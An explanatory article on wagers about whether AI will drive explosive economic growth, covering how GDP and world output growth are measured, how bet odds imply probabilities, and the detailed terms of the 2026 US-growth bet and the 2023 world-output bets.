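# Bets on explosive economic growth from AI: what they test and how they should be resolved

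## Growth rates, GDP and how a bet is scored

The explosive growth hypothesis holds that once AI can do most of the work people now do, economic output will grow by 15 or 30 percent a year, or even faster, compared with 2 or 3 percent today. Since 2023, several people, including economists, AI researchers and a philosopher, have bet money on whether this will happen. Someone can be optimistic about AI and still bet against explosive growth. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on the technology but think double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

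Both sides start from a long, steady record of growth in the leading economies, where output per person has risen about 2 percent a year since 1900 (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas 2026) collects some predictions of much faster growth. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to factor "economic doublings" into their expectations for the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year", though he added that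 regulation and social resistance might delay it.

Moll and Imas compare these numbers with growth of 4 to 5 percent, which they offer as a reasonable baseline, not a forecast. Even that would be more than twice the usual pace. Musk's near-term guess is close to this baseline. In September 2026, he expected AI to lift US growth from roughly 2 to 4 percent the following year, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

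### What the percentages measure

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. Because prices rise, a bigger dollar total does not necessarily mean more output. Statisticians divide the dollar total by a price index to get real GDP. If the dollar total rises 6 percent while prices rise 3 percent, real GDP has grown by about 2.9 percent.

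Haircuts, steel and software have no common unit, so statisticians can't simply add them up to get real GDP. Instead, they combine the growth of each according to its share of spending. As the Stanford economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, "real GDP is not a quantity". A product can become a thousand times more plentiful but add little to measured growth if its price collapses and people end up spending almost nothing on it.

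GDP per capita is real GDP divided by the human population. Gross world product (GWP) is GDP summed over all countries. GWP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, according to Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). This is faster than the 2 percent for leading economies because of population growth and catch-up growth, the fast growth of poorer countries that adopt technology already in use elsewhere.

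At high growth rates, it matters a great deal whether a bet is scored on one country's GDP or on gross world product (GWP), because the outcome of a GWP bet depends largely on how widely a boom spreads. Suppose an economy that makes up a quarter of world output grows by 15 percent in a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. World output then grows by only 6 percent. For world output to grow by 30 percent with the rest of the world still at 3 percent, that one economy would have to more than double in a year.

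Many published forecasts concern productivity instead of GDP. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can part company with GDP if AI puts people out of work: when output per hour rises 10 percent and hours fall 5 percent, GDP rises by only 4.5 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) is narrower again. It is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital (machines, buildings, software) do not explain. Economists work it out with a simple piece of accounting:

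growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about 40 cents of each dollar in the United States by the figures in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026). A rise in TFP makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital over time. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, the equation gives a rule of thumb that labour productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by (1 − α). With α at 0.4, one percentage point of TFP growth leads to about 1.7 points of labour productivity growth.

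The same research can therefore produce two estimates of growth. TIME reported an estimate by Anthropic researchers that current AI models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. They multiplied this by labour's 60 percent share to get 1.1 points of total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told the magazine that in economic models of this kind, labour productivity growth equals GDP growth if the supply of labour stays fixed. By that reasoning, the 1.8 figure should be compared with a GDP forecast, and the 1.1 figure would understate the effect on GDP growth.

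Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, gathered 14 published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is for US total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. The OECD's estimate is 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. The highest comes from an Epoch AI model in which world output grows by 30 percent a year, but that is the total growth rate, not the amount AI adds. Cunningham also lists 18 points for a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, where 18 percent is again the total. Converting everything to the same measure would narrow the range only a little, because the forecasters disagree by far more than a conversion factor of 1.7 can explain. But a bettor who mistook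 a TFP forecast for a GDP forecast could misjudge the odds on any threshold close to normal growth.

### What compounding does

Growth compounds because each year's rate applies to a total that includes earlier growth. At a constant yearly rate g, output after t years is (1 + g)^t times its starting level, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
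|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 14.2 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that gets them there. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that pace would make people a hundred times as rich. They suspect that most people would arrive at lower growth rates this way than if asked for a rate directly. The exercise tests intuitions but provides no evidence about AI, since someone with good reasons to expect a tenfold rise can accept the growth rate it implies.

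A delay in faster growth raises the rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of those 15 years, doubling income by the end requires growth of about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires about 25 percent a year.

People use the word "doubling" loosely. Moll and Imas read Douglas's remark as a claim of 100 percent growth a year, which would make the economy 1,024 times as large after a decade. But his words could also mean two or three doublings over the 2030s, which would need growth of about 15 or 23 percent a year. His remark alone does not show whether he meant something near Amodei's range or far outside it.

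A single headline rate can also mislead, because growth may reach it only at the end of a period. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's economists, describes three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, intended as illustrations rather than predictions. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the "substantial" scenario, the economy grows at about twice its normal rate. Growth reaches 15 percent a year only in the "extreme" scenario. Anthropic describes that rate as a doubling every 4.5 years, though doubling takes about five years at 15 percent, and doubling in 4.5 years requires nearly 17 percent. GDP in the extreme scenario is $44.4 trillion in 2030, a figure that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, according to Financial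 Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. Since GDP starts at a little over $30 trillion in 2026, growth averages roughly 10 percent a year. In that scenario, a bet that growth will reach 12 percent in at least one year would win, but a bet that it will average 12 percent over the four years would lose.

### Where the 30 percent threshold comes from

The usual definition of explosive growth, from Davidson, is gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year. He wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI might transform the world. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world output to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, around ten times the current rate, and had estimated about a 50 percent chance of it arriving by 2050. Davidson asked whether economics gave strong reasons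 to dismiss such fast growth. Growth had already risen tenfold once, from 0.3 to 3 percent over a few hundred years, and his threshold marks another tenfold rise, though economic theory gives no reason to choose 30 percent over 25 or 35.

Others keep the factor of ten but don't specify a growth rate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy the same year, Besiroglu proposed a stricter test, which requires at least ten times the annual growth of the past century for at least a decade. Clancy applied this to GDP per capita, where ten times the usual growth is 20 percent a year, and calculated that a decade at that rate would bring as much progress as about 90 years at the old one.

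How long the growth lasts matters more than whether it is 20 or 30 percent. One year of 30 percent growth in world output equals about nine years at 3 percent, which would be extraordinary but is a small fraction of what Besiroglu had in mind. Bettors have nonetheless preferred to test a single year, because it is easier to check and can settle a bet early. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders agreed to bet on whether real GWP will exceed 130 percent of its previous yearly peak before 2043, a test reproduced in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the written agreement between Moll and four others, uses 15 percent growth in US GDP per capita by the end of 2033.

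The lower number suits a shorter deadline and a single country, and it is still more than seven times normal growth. A useful threshold also has to fall where the two parties' expectations differ. People who expect 5 percent growth and people who expect 20 percent can bet against each other at 15 percent, but at 50 percent they might both take the same side.

### From odds to probabilities

The stakes of a bet indicate something about what each side believes. Suppose someone puts up $1 and stands to win $4. If p is the chance of winning, the average gain is 4p − (1 − p) dollars, which is zero when p is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. In general, the break-even probability is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the possible winnings. An even-money bet breaks even at 50 percent, and a bet at 9 to 1 breaks even at 10 percent.

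The 2026 agreement has these 4 to 1 odds. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. A person who gives fast growth a 30 percent chance expects to gain 50 cents for each dollar staked on it, while a person who gives it 10 percent expects to lose 50 cents. Moll risks four dollars to win one, so he needs to be at least 80 percent sure that fast growth will not come. The bet therefore divides people who put the chance of fast growth above 20 percent from people who put it below, rather than those who think it likely from those who think it impossible. Someone who puts it at 25 percent has good reason to bet on fast growth, even though they think they will probably lose.

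This arithmetic assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. In a boom that makes everyone much richer, an extra dollar may matter less. If the fast-growth bettor values a dollar in that world half as much as in an ordinary one, the $4 prize counts as $2 and the break-even probability rises from 20 to 33 percent. The probability implied by the odds is then a lower bound on that bettor's confidence, if money is the only motive. A bettor who also wants reputation or publicity may accept the same odds with less confidence.

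### What a forecast needs before anyone can bet on it

Alex Tabarrok, an economist known for the quip that a bet is a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side was bluffing this time, and that he would side with Moll. The tax is the money a bettor loses by being wrong. Even before any money changes hands, writing down the terms forces a forecaster to make choices that a prediction in an essay or a post can leave open.

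Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent growth could refer to the United States or the world, to total output or output per person, and to one exceptional year or an average. A bet has to name a data series, which fixes the country, the measure and the agency that publishes it. It also needs a threshold and a starting level from which to measure growth. An economy that shrinks by 20 percent and then returns to its previous output has grown by 25 percent from its low point. Measuring from the prior peak, the highest level reached before the period in question, excludes that kind of recovery.

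A bet also needs a deadline. Without one, the sceptic can never collect, because the person who predicted a boom can always say that it has yet to arrive. Finally, someone has to decide doubtful cases, because statistical agencies revise their figures and sometimes discontinue a series. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* uses an official series of US real GDP per capita, sets a threshold of 15 percent above the prior peak and a deadline at the end of 2033, and leaves disputes to a neutral arbiter whom the parties have yet to name.

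## The 2026 bet on 15 percent growth in the United States by 2033

Moll proposed the bet in a post on the social network X on 14 August 2026, and MacAskill posted suggested terms the same day. By 16 August they had agreed on the odds and the wording, and three more people had put up money. The summary of the terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, lists three separate bets at 4 to 1 instead of a common pool.

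| Fast-growth side | Stake | No-fast-growth side | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

Each person pays or collects only within a pair, so MacAskill would collect only from Moll, and a default by Ho would not affect him. Ho's stake is $200,000 of the $240,000 on his side.

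On 1 September, Moll announced that Imas had joined him and Albanie had raised his stake, bringing the total to $425,000, in a post reproduced by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) in *Roundup #88*. The extra $125,000 would fit another $25,000 from Albanie against $100,000 from Imas, if they kept to the same odds. Albanie and Imas are colleagues at Google DeepMind, the AI company.

More people may have joined since then. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the economist Arnold Kling wrote in November that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson was on Moll's. Kling also wrote that Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won, double the sums in the August terms. A second $10,000 stake against another $40,000 from Moll would explain the difference, but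 EconoTimes gave no breakdown and its account is second-hand.

### The growth test

The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per capita, in any quarter up to the last quarter of 2033, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure up to one year earlier. If y(Q) is real GDP per capita in quarter Q, the condition is:

y(Q) ≥ 1.15 × the highest y in any quarter up to Q − 4

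The three quarters just before Q do not count towards the peak. If they counted, output per head would have to rise by 15 percent in a single quarter. In an economy that grows steadily, the highest eligible figure is the one from four quarters before Q, so the rule amounts to ordinary year-on-year growth.

Winning the bet requires US output per head to grow 15 percent over four consecutive quarters, an average of about 3.6 percent per quarter. A news report of 15 percent growth in one quarter would not be enough, because such reports usually give an annual rate, which is how much output would grow in a year if that quarter's growth continued.

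Even so, a quarterly test is easier to pass than a calendar-year test. Suppose income per head is 100 throughout 2030, rises to 104, 108, 112 and 116 over the four quarters of 2031, and then stays at 116. By the end of 2031 it is 16 percent above the previous peak, and the fast-growth side wins. But average income in 2031 is only 110, so calendar-year growth is 10 percent in 2031 and 5.5 percent in 2032. Moll and Imas describe the bet as a claim that growth will stay below 15 percent "in every year through 2033", which a reader could easily take to mean calendar years.

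The parties wrote down a reason for measuring growth from the previous peak, though they did so for few of their other rules. The rule, which Moll posted about on 15 August, is meant to exclude a rebound like the one that followed the Covid recession. It also excludes some genuine growth. If a financial crisis cut income per head from 100 to 90 and an AI boom then lifted it to 112 within a year, income would have grown by 24 percent from the bottom but would be only 12 percent above the old peak. That is short of the 15 percent needed, so the fast-growth side would not yet have won. The rule can make the test harder to meet than one based on ordinary year-on-year growth, but it can never make it easier.

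All the figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts. The bet names one of its series, A939RX, so that neither side can choose a more favourable measure later. Naming the series also fixes the adjustment for inflation. The BEA uses a price index that covers everything the country produces, and a different index, such as one for consumer prices, would give a different growth rate from the same dollar totals. The series is currently in 2017 dollars, but if the BEA moves to a later base year, all the figures will change in roughly the same proportion and growth rates will stay about the same.

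The test uses output per head, so if the population is growing, total GDP has to grow by slightly more than 15 percent. With population growth of 0.5 percent in a year, for example, total GDP has to grow by about 15.6 percent.

That small difference could decide the bet. With the same population growth, the 15 percent growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be only 14.4 percent per head, and the fast-growth side would lose. Anthropic's doubling time of 4.5 years implies faster growth, about 16 percent per head, and at that pace the fast-growth side would win.

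MacAskill posted another clause on 15 August, which states that "per capita" refers only to humans. If statisticians began counting AI systems in the population, GDP per capita could fall while every human became richer. Counting one AI system for each person would halve the figure. Such a change would hurt the fast-growth side most, because a boom driven by large numbers of AI workers would also increase the population count.

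### How the bet settles

The fast-growth side can collect as soon as a BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. If growth passes the threshold in the second quarter of 2030, for example, the bet ends that year. The other side has to wait until the BEA first publishes its figure for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034, because it loses if any quarter up to and including that one qualifies.

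The BEA normally publishes three estimates for each quarter, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends, as more data come in. If a release puts growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties use the third estimate for that quarter. This keeps a small error in an early estimate from deciding who wins the bet.

A first estimate outside that band can settle the bet. For example, a first estimate of 16 percent would settle it at once, even if the third estimate was 14.8 percent. The parties agreed that later revisions would not reopen a settled bet. Otherwise the winner could never safely spend the money, because the BEA keeps revising its figures for years.

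The rules treat the last quarter differently from earlier ones. If the first estimate for the end of 2033 is 14.3 percent, the no-fast-growth side wins immediately, even if the third estimate is later 15.1 percent. If a quarter in 2031 had the same two estimates, the fast-growth side would win, because the bet would still be open when the third estimate appeared.

If the result is disputed or ambiguous, for example because the BEA has abandoned the series, a neutral arbiter will decide it. The parties left the choice of arbiter for later, which saved time in August 2026 but means they may have to agree on one during a dispute, when each side can guess which candidates would favour it.

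All the stakes are in August 2026 dollars, and the parties will adjust them using the US consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation a year, a debt of $10,000 would become roughly $12,500 by early 2034. Without this adjustment, the no-fast-growth side would have borne most of the loss from inflation, since it can collect only at the end. The consumer price index suits this purpose better than the BEA's GDP price index because it tracks the prices of what the winners can buy.

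The bettors have not put money into escrow, where a third party would hold it until the bet is over. Escrow would have kept them from investing the original $300,000 for more than seven years. They rely on reputation instead, which leaves some risk that a loser will not pay. If a fast-growth bettor puts this risk at 10 percent, a $4 prize is worth $3.60 on average, and the break-even probability rises from 20 to about 22 percent.

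If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety and governance or on reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The other bettors take cash. Because his winnings would go to charity, MacAskill has to consider how much good the money could do in a boom, rather than how much an extra dollar would matter to him. A grant for AI safety might be unusually valuable then, or it might arrive too late to affect how companies build the technology.

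### Two invented growth paths

The side with the less accurate view of the economy can win the bet. Two hypothetical paths for income per head illustrate this. On the gradual path, income grows by 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 percent in the years 2027 to 2033. On the jump path, it grows by 15 percent in 2027 and then stops growing. The table shows income in the last quarter of each year, starting from 100 at the end of 2026, with steady growth of 2 percent for comparison.

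| Year | Gradual path | Jump path | Steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2027 | 103.0 | 115.0 | 102.0 |
| 2028 | 107.1 | 115.0 | 104.0 |
| 2029 | 113.5 | 115.0 | 106.1 |
| 2030 | 122.6 | 115.0 | 108.2 |
| 2031 | 134.9 | 115.0 | 110.4 |
| 2032 | 151.1 | 115.0 | 112.6 |
| 2033 | 172.2 | 115.0 | 114.9 |

On the gradual path, people become 72 percent richer in seven years. Growth averages about 8 percent a year, four times the usual pace, and is still speeding up at the end. The fast-growth side loses the bet anyway, because growth reaches only 14 percent, below the 15 percent threshold. Growth of 16 percent in 2034 wouldn't count, because it would come a year after the deadline.

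On the jump path, the fast-growth side wins the bet in early 2028, when the BEA publishes its figures for the end of 2027. Yet by 2033 people are almost exactly as rich as they would have been with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year.

A jump followed by stagnation seems unlikely if AI is the cause, since a technology able to raise output by 15 percent in one year would probably go on raising it. Gradual acceleration is the more realistic concern. To go from about 2 percent in 2026 to 15 percent in 2033, the growth rate would have to rise by nearly two percentage points every year. If it rose steadily but more slowly, the person betting on 15 percent growth would lose, even if the acceleration continued long after 2033.

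Moll would win the bet on the gradual path even though growth would have passed 10 percent in 2032, which he and Imas consider extremely unlikely. Under their baseline, people would be only about 36 percent richer by the end of 2033. Moll would win even if growth were 14 percent in all seven years, which would make people two and a half times as rich. The fast-growth side would also lose at most of the growth rates in Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent.

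The bet also differs from the argument behind it in its deadline. Moll and Imas make a claim about the period up to roughly 2036 or 2041, but the bet ends in 2033. If a boom began in 2036, they would be wrong, but Moll would already have been paid. Someone who expects explosive growth in the late 2030s could reasonably take Moll's side.

AI could also transform much of work without bringing growth near the 15 percent threshold. In Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but GDP that year is only 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI, according to Financial Express. Firms in that scenario do not use AI for every task it can do.

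### No clause about the cause of growth

The agreement's title refers to "AI-driven growth", but no clause requires AI to be the cause, so any growth that meets the threshold counts. US growth during the Second World War would have met it, and another mobilisation on that scale could win the bet for the fast-growth side even if AI contributed little.

Someone deciding whether to bet should therefore add up the chances of every possible cause. Suppose a person gives 15 percent growth an 18 percent chance of happening because of AI and a 3 percent chance of happening for any other reason, for a total of 21 percent. Betting on fast growth at 4 to 1 is justified only if the chance is above 20 percent, so the total is just enough, but the chance of an AI boom alone is not.

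Even growth that involves AI may come from building it rather than using it. Spending on new data centres adds to GDP when American workers and suppliers do the building, whether or not the AI ever makes anyone more productive. EconoTimes cited a Business Today report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. A much larger construction boom would count towards the 15 percent, just as output from AI workers would.

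An attribution clause would have been hard to apply because GDP statistics do not separate growth due to AI from other growth. An arbiter would have had to choose between economists' models. Without the clause, anyone can check the result, and the bet loses little relevance to AI as long as war and other unusual causes of growth remain unlikely.

The side betting against fast growth can also win for reasons that have little to do with economics. Smith reported in September that a bipartisan majority of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. If Congress responded with a law that held back the most capable systems until 2034, Moll would probably win, but nobody would learn whether those systems could have produced 15 percent growth. If Moll won because a cyberattack damaged the economy, the result would fit the case against a boom, since Moll and Imas list AI-driven cyber incidents among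 their reasons for doubting one.

### Why the two sides disagree

MacAskill's case depends on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up the research that makes AI better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. For MacAskill to win the bet, that progress also has to raise measured US output per person by 15 percent in a single year before 2034. Someone could accept the argument about research and still expect factories, regulators and customers to delay that growth past the deadline.

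Patel, whom Kling placed on the same side, makes an argument that depends less on scientific discovery. In a podcast excerpt on CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on economic growth*, he said that slow population growth had been the main bottleneck and that AI would remove it. Firms could build data centres and robots to do people's work, and some of those robots could build more robot factories. He expects growth of 20 percent or more once this cycle is under way. Counting only humans in the population suits his argument well, since the extra machines' output would raise income per head without increasing the population. But in the excerpt he didn't say when the cycle would begin, and the timing is crucial for a bet that ends in 2033.

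Moll accepts that growth of this kind is possible. He and Imas write that standard growth theory does not rule out double-digit rates, and that a textbook model can produce them. But they object that several conditions have to hold together, including automation across the whole economy, enough investment, and enough buyers for the output. They group these conditions into five assumptions and think that each may not hold in reality.

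The strength of this objection depends on how the five assumptions are related. If they were independent and each had a 72 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be a little under 20 percent, close to the bet's break-even point. But they are probably not independent. AI good enough to automate research would also make it easier to automate the rest of the economy, and the prospect of large profits would encourage firms to invest. Such links make all five more likely to hold together than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. A fast-growth bettor could therefore doubt every assumption and still put the chance of a boom above 20 percent.

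Moll could take the bet with less confidence than he expresses in his writing. He needs to be only a little over 80 percent sure of winning to accept these odds, whereas "extremely unlikely" suggests he is much surer than that. If he puts the chance of losing at 2 percent, his original bet with MacAskill has an expected gain of $9,000, from a 98 percent chance of winning $10,000 and a 2 percent chance of losing $40,000. His willingness to offer 4 to 1 does not show that he would offer 20 to 1.

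Moll and Imas also suggest that many people in AI expect faster growth mainly because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. They add that some may be engaging in motivated reasoning or may find the mathematics of growth theory seductive. Smith observed that the fast-growth bettors were mostly AI researchers and their opponents mostly economists, which gives the first explanation some support. But Imas and Albanie work at the same AI company and have bet against each other, so surroundings cannot be the whole explanation. The split between the two professions could also arise because AI researchers know more about what is coming, or because economists are too attached to past trends.

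### How others received the bet

Tabarrok, who sided with Moll, called the disagreement "genuine and important" on Marginal Revolution. Smith called the bet "pretty epic", but he described the fast-growth bettors as forecasting 15 percent growth. He contrasted this with a figure of 5.3 percent from AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute.

That comparison overstates what the fast-growth bettors have to believe. At 4 to 1 odds, the bet can be worth taking even if they think a boom is unlikely, and they need only one exceptional four-quarter period before 2034 to win. A bettor could agree with the AI experts about the most likely growth rate and disagree only about the chance of an extreme result.

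Kling's roundup also covered the economist Gad Levanon, who expects a second boom in AI-related investment and average US GDP growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. EconoTimes noted that this is above current projections. Growth of 4 percent would still have to almost quadruple to meet the terms of the bet.

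## The 2023 bets on 30 percent growth in world output by 2043

Three years before Moll proposed his bet on US growth, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made two bets on faster growth with a later deadline. The first was with Ted Sanders, a forecaster with a doctorate in physics. The economist Bryan Caplan agreed to the second in July 2023 and published the terms of both on his blog, Bet On It.

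| | Barnett and Sanders | Barnett and Caplan |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett wins if, before 2043, | real GWP or world primary energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak | real GWP exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak |
| Barnett's stake | $1,000 | $500 |
| Opponent's stake | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Payment | value of shares bought on 1 July 2023 | value of shares bought on 27 July 2023 |

The odds are 4 to 1 in both cases, so Barnett breaks even at a 20 percent chance of winning. MacAskill has the same break-even point in the 2026 bet. Barnett has nine more years than MacAskill, but he needs growth twice as fast, and across the whole world instead of one country.

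Barnett and Caplan's bet is void if either man dies before it resolves. This slightly favors Barnett, because he could collect early if a boom came in, say, 2035, while Caplan can collect only if both men live until 2043.

The two men had bet before. After ChatGPT got a D on one of Caplan's economics midterms, he bet $500 at even odds in *AI Bet!*, in January 2023, that no AI would get an A on at least five of six such exams by January 2029. He thought at least 95 percent of new technologies fell far short of their promise. By July he expected to lose the bet but was still willing to make another.

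In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought extremely dangerous AI might be only three to seven years away. Barnett conceded in March 2023, a few months before he bet on explosive growth.

### The energy alternative

Sanders also loses if world primary energy use rises more than 30 percent above its previous peak. Primary energy is the energy in sources such as coal, crude oil and wind before power stations and refineries convert it. Barnett used the same two thresholds to define transformative AI in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). He explained in a footnote that AI might transform the world without GDP showing it, for example if statisticians badly mismeasured output. Energy use could still show the change, because data centres and robot factories would need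 power.

The energy clause can only help Barnett, since either condition is enough for him to win, but it probably doesn't help much. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected world output to pass the 130 percent mark in 2055 but energy use to pass it only in 2073 (*In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%*, 2020). Output can grow faster than energy use if machines become more efficient, or if people spend more on things that take little energy to make.

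The clause could also cause a dispute over how to count primary energy. Some agencies count a unit of solar electricity as one unit, while others count it as about two and a half, the amount of fuel a power station would have burned to produce it. If solar panels supplied most of the new energy, the world could pass the threshold under one method but not the other.

### How statisticians add up the world economy

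International organisations estimate GWP from the GDP figures that national statistical offices compile in their own currencies. They adjust these figures for inflation, convert them to a common unit and add them up.

The terms on Caplan's blog don't specify whose estimate of world output counts. Barnett gave some of the detail in *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?*, a question he wrote for the play-money betting site Manifold and described as the subject of his bet with Caplan. He listed the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations as the main sources. A figure above the threshold from any one of them would be enough, though he reserved the right to exclude sources he thought unreliable.

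These organisations can convert currencies at market exchange rates, the rates at which banks trade currencies, or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same goods at the same price everywhere. At PPP, a haircut in Delhi counts for as much as a similar haircut in New York. Poorer countries, where many things are cheap, therefore make up a larger share of the world economy at PPP than at market rates.

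The choice between PPP and market exchange rates affects even ordinary growth rates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, gave a headline forecast of 3.1 percent world growth in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2027, using PPP. At market exchange rates, which give less weight to fast-growing poorer countries, the forecast was 2.6 percent for both years. In July the IMF changed the headline figures to 3.0 and 3.4 percent, as the Australian Industry Group (2026) reported.

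Neither the published terms nor Barnett's Manifold question specifies whether to measure world output at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). The choice would hardly matter if growth sped up equally everywhere, but it could decide the bet in an uneven boom. The IMF put world output in 2026 at $126 trillion at market rates and $223 trillion at PPP. US output, at a little over $30 trillion, is about a quarter of the world total at market rates and about 14 percent at PPP. If the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, US output would have to more than double in a year for Barnett to win at market rates, and nearly triple at PPP. A boom centred on India would count for more at PPP than at market rates.

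Recent IMF figures also show how much the words "real" and "previous peak" matter. The dollar value of world output rose by 14 percent in 2021, but real growth at market exchange rates was 6.5 percent, and real output was 3.3 percent above its 2019 peak.

### Copyable workers and building permits

Like Patel, Barnett starts with the number of workers. Firms can copy software cheaply, so if AI could do people's jobs, the workforce could grow as fast as factories produced hardware. Some of the new workers would also do research that improved the AI. Barnett expects physical bottlenecks to stop this acceleration eventually, but perhaps only once growth is extremely fast by today's standards.

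He also offers a calculation in which nobody invents anything new after AI matches human workers. He assumes that software could do as much useful work as a human brain with the same amount of computing, about 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 prices, a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 operations, so a year of such work, running day and night, would have cost about $79,000. Barnett calculated that reinvesting about 45 percent of economic output in computing hardware would then produce growth above 30 percent a year. The world now invests only about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses and roads. Cheaper computing would reduce the share needed.

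Hardware was also Barnett's reason for doubting that the boom would come quickly. He estimated that the world's advanced AI chips in 2023 could support at most about 10 million human-equivalent workers, compared with about 3 billion human workers. He put the chance of transformative AI within four years at about 1 percent.

He put the probability of transformative AI before 2043 at 47 percent. That overstates his chance of winning, because his definition of transformative AI included a third outcome that the bets leave out, in which fewer than one billion humans are left alive. If this outcome accounted for 7 of the 47 percentage points, his chance of winning would be 40 percent, twice the break-even probability. His later forecasts were for a much smaller acceleration. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for US growth above 5 percent as between 2035 and 2040.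 If growth passed 5 percent only then, the world would have just a few years to reach 30 percent by 2043. He could still win if AI progressed faster than his median forecast.

Caplan thinks Barnett exaggerates the importance of AI because Barnett is concentrating on it. He argues that resource shortages, distribution problems and political obstacles will hold the technology back, however good it is. He considers politics the worst of these and gives nuclear power as an example of an industry that regulation has stifled. He also dismisses the idea that AI could talk regulators into approving everything, because he thinks there is a limit to how persuasive any being can be.

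Caplan asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when builders wait a decade for permits. But Barnett needs only 30 percent growth in a year to win the bet. Permit delays that prevent a doubling might still allow that, so Caplan's example doesn't show that Barnett will lose.

His argument is stronger when applied to the world as a whole. Countries that resisted AI might eventually be outcompeted, as one reader replied on the blog, but until then their slower growth would lower the world average. If countries producing half of world output kept growing at 3 percent, the other half would have to grow by 57 percent in a year for Barnett to win.

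Sanders has different reasons for doubt. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each step towards it, given the earlier steps, and multiplied the results to get a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

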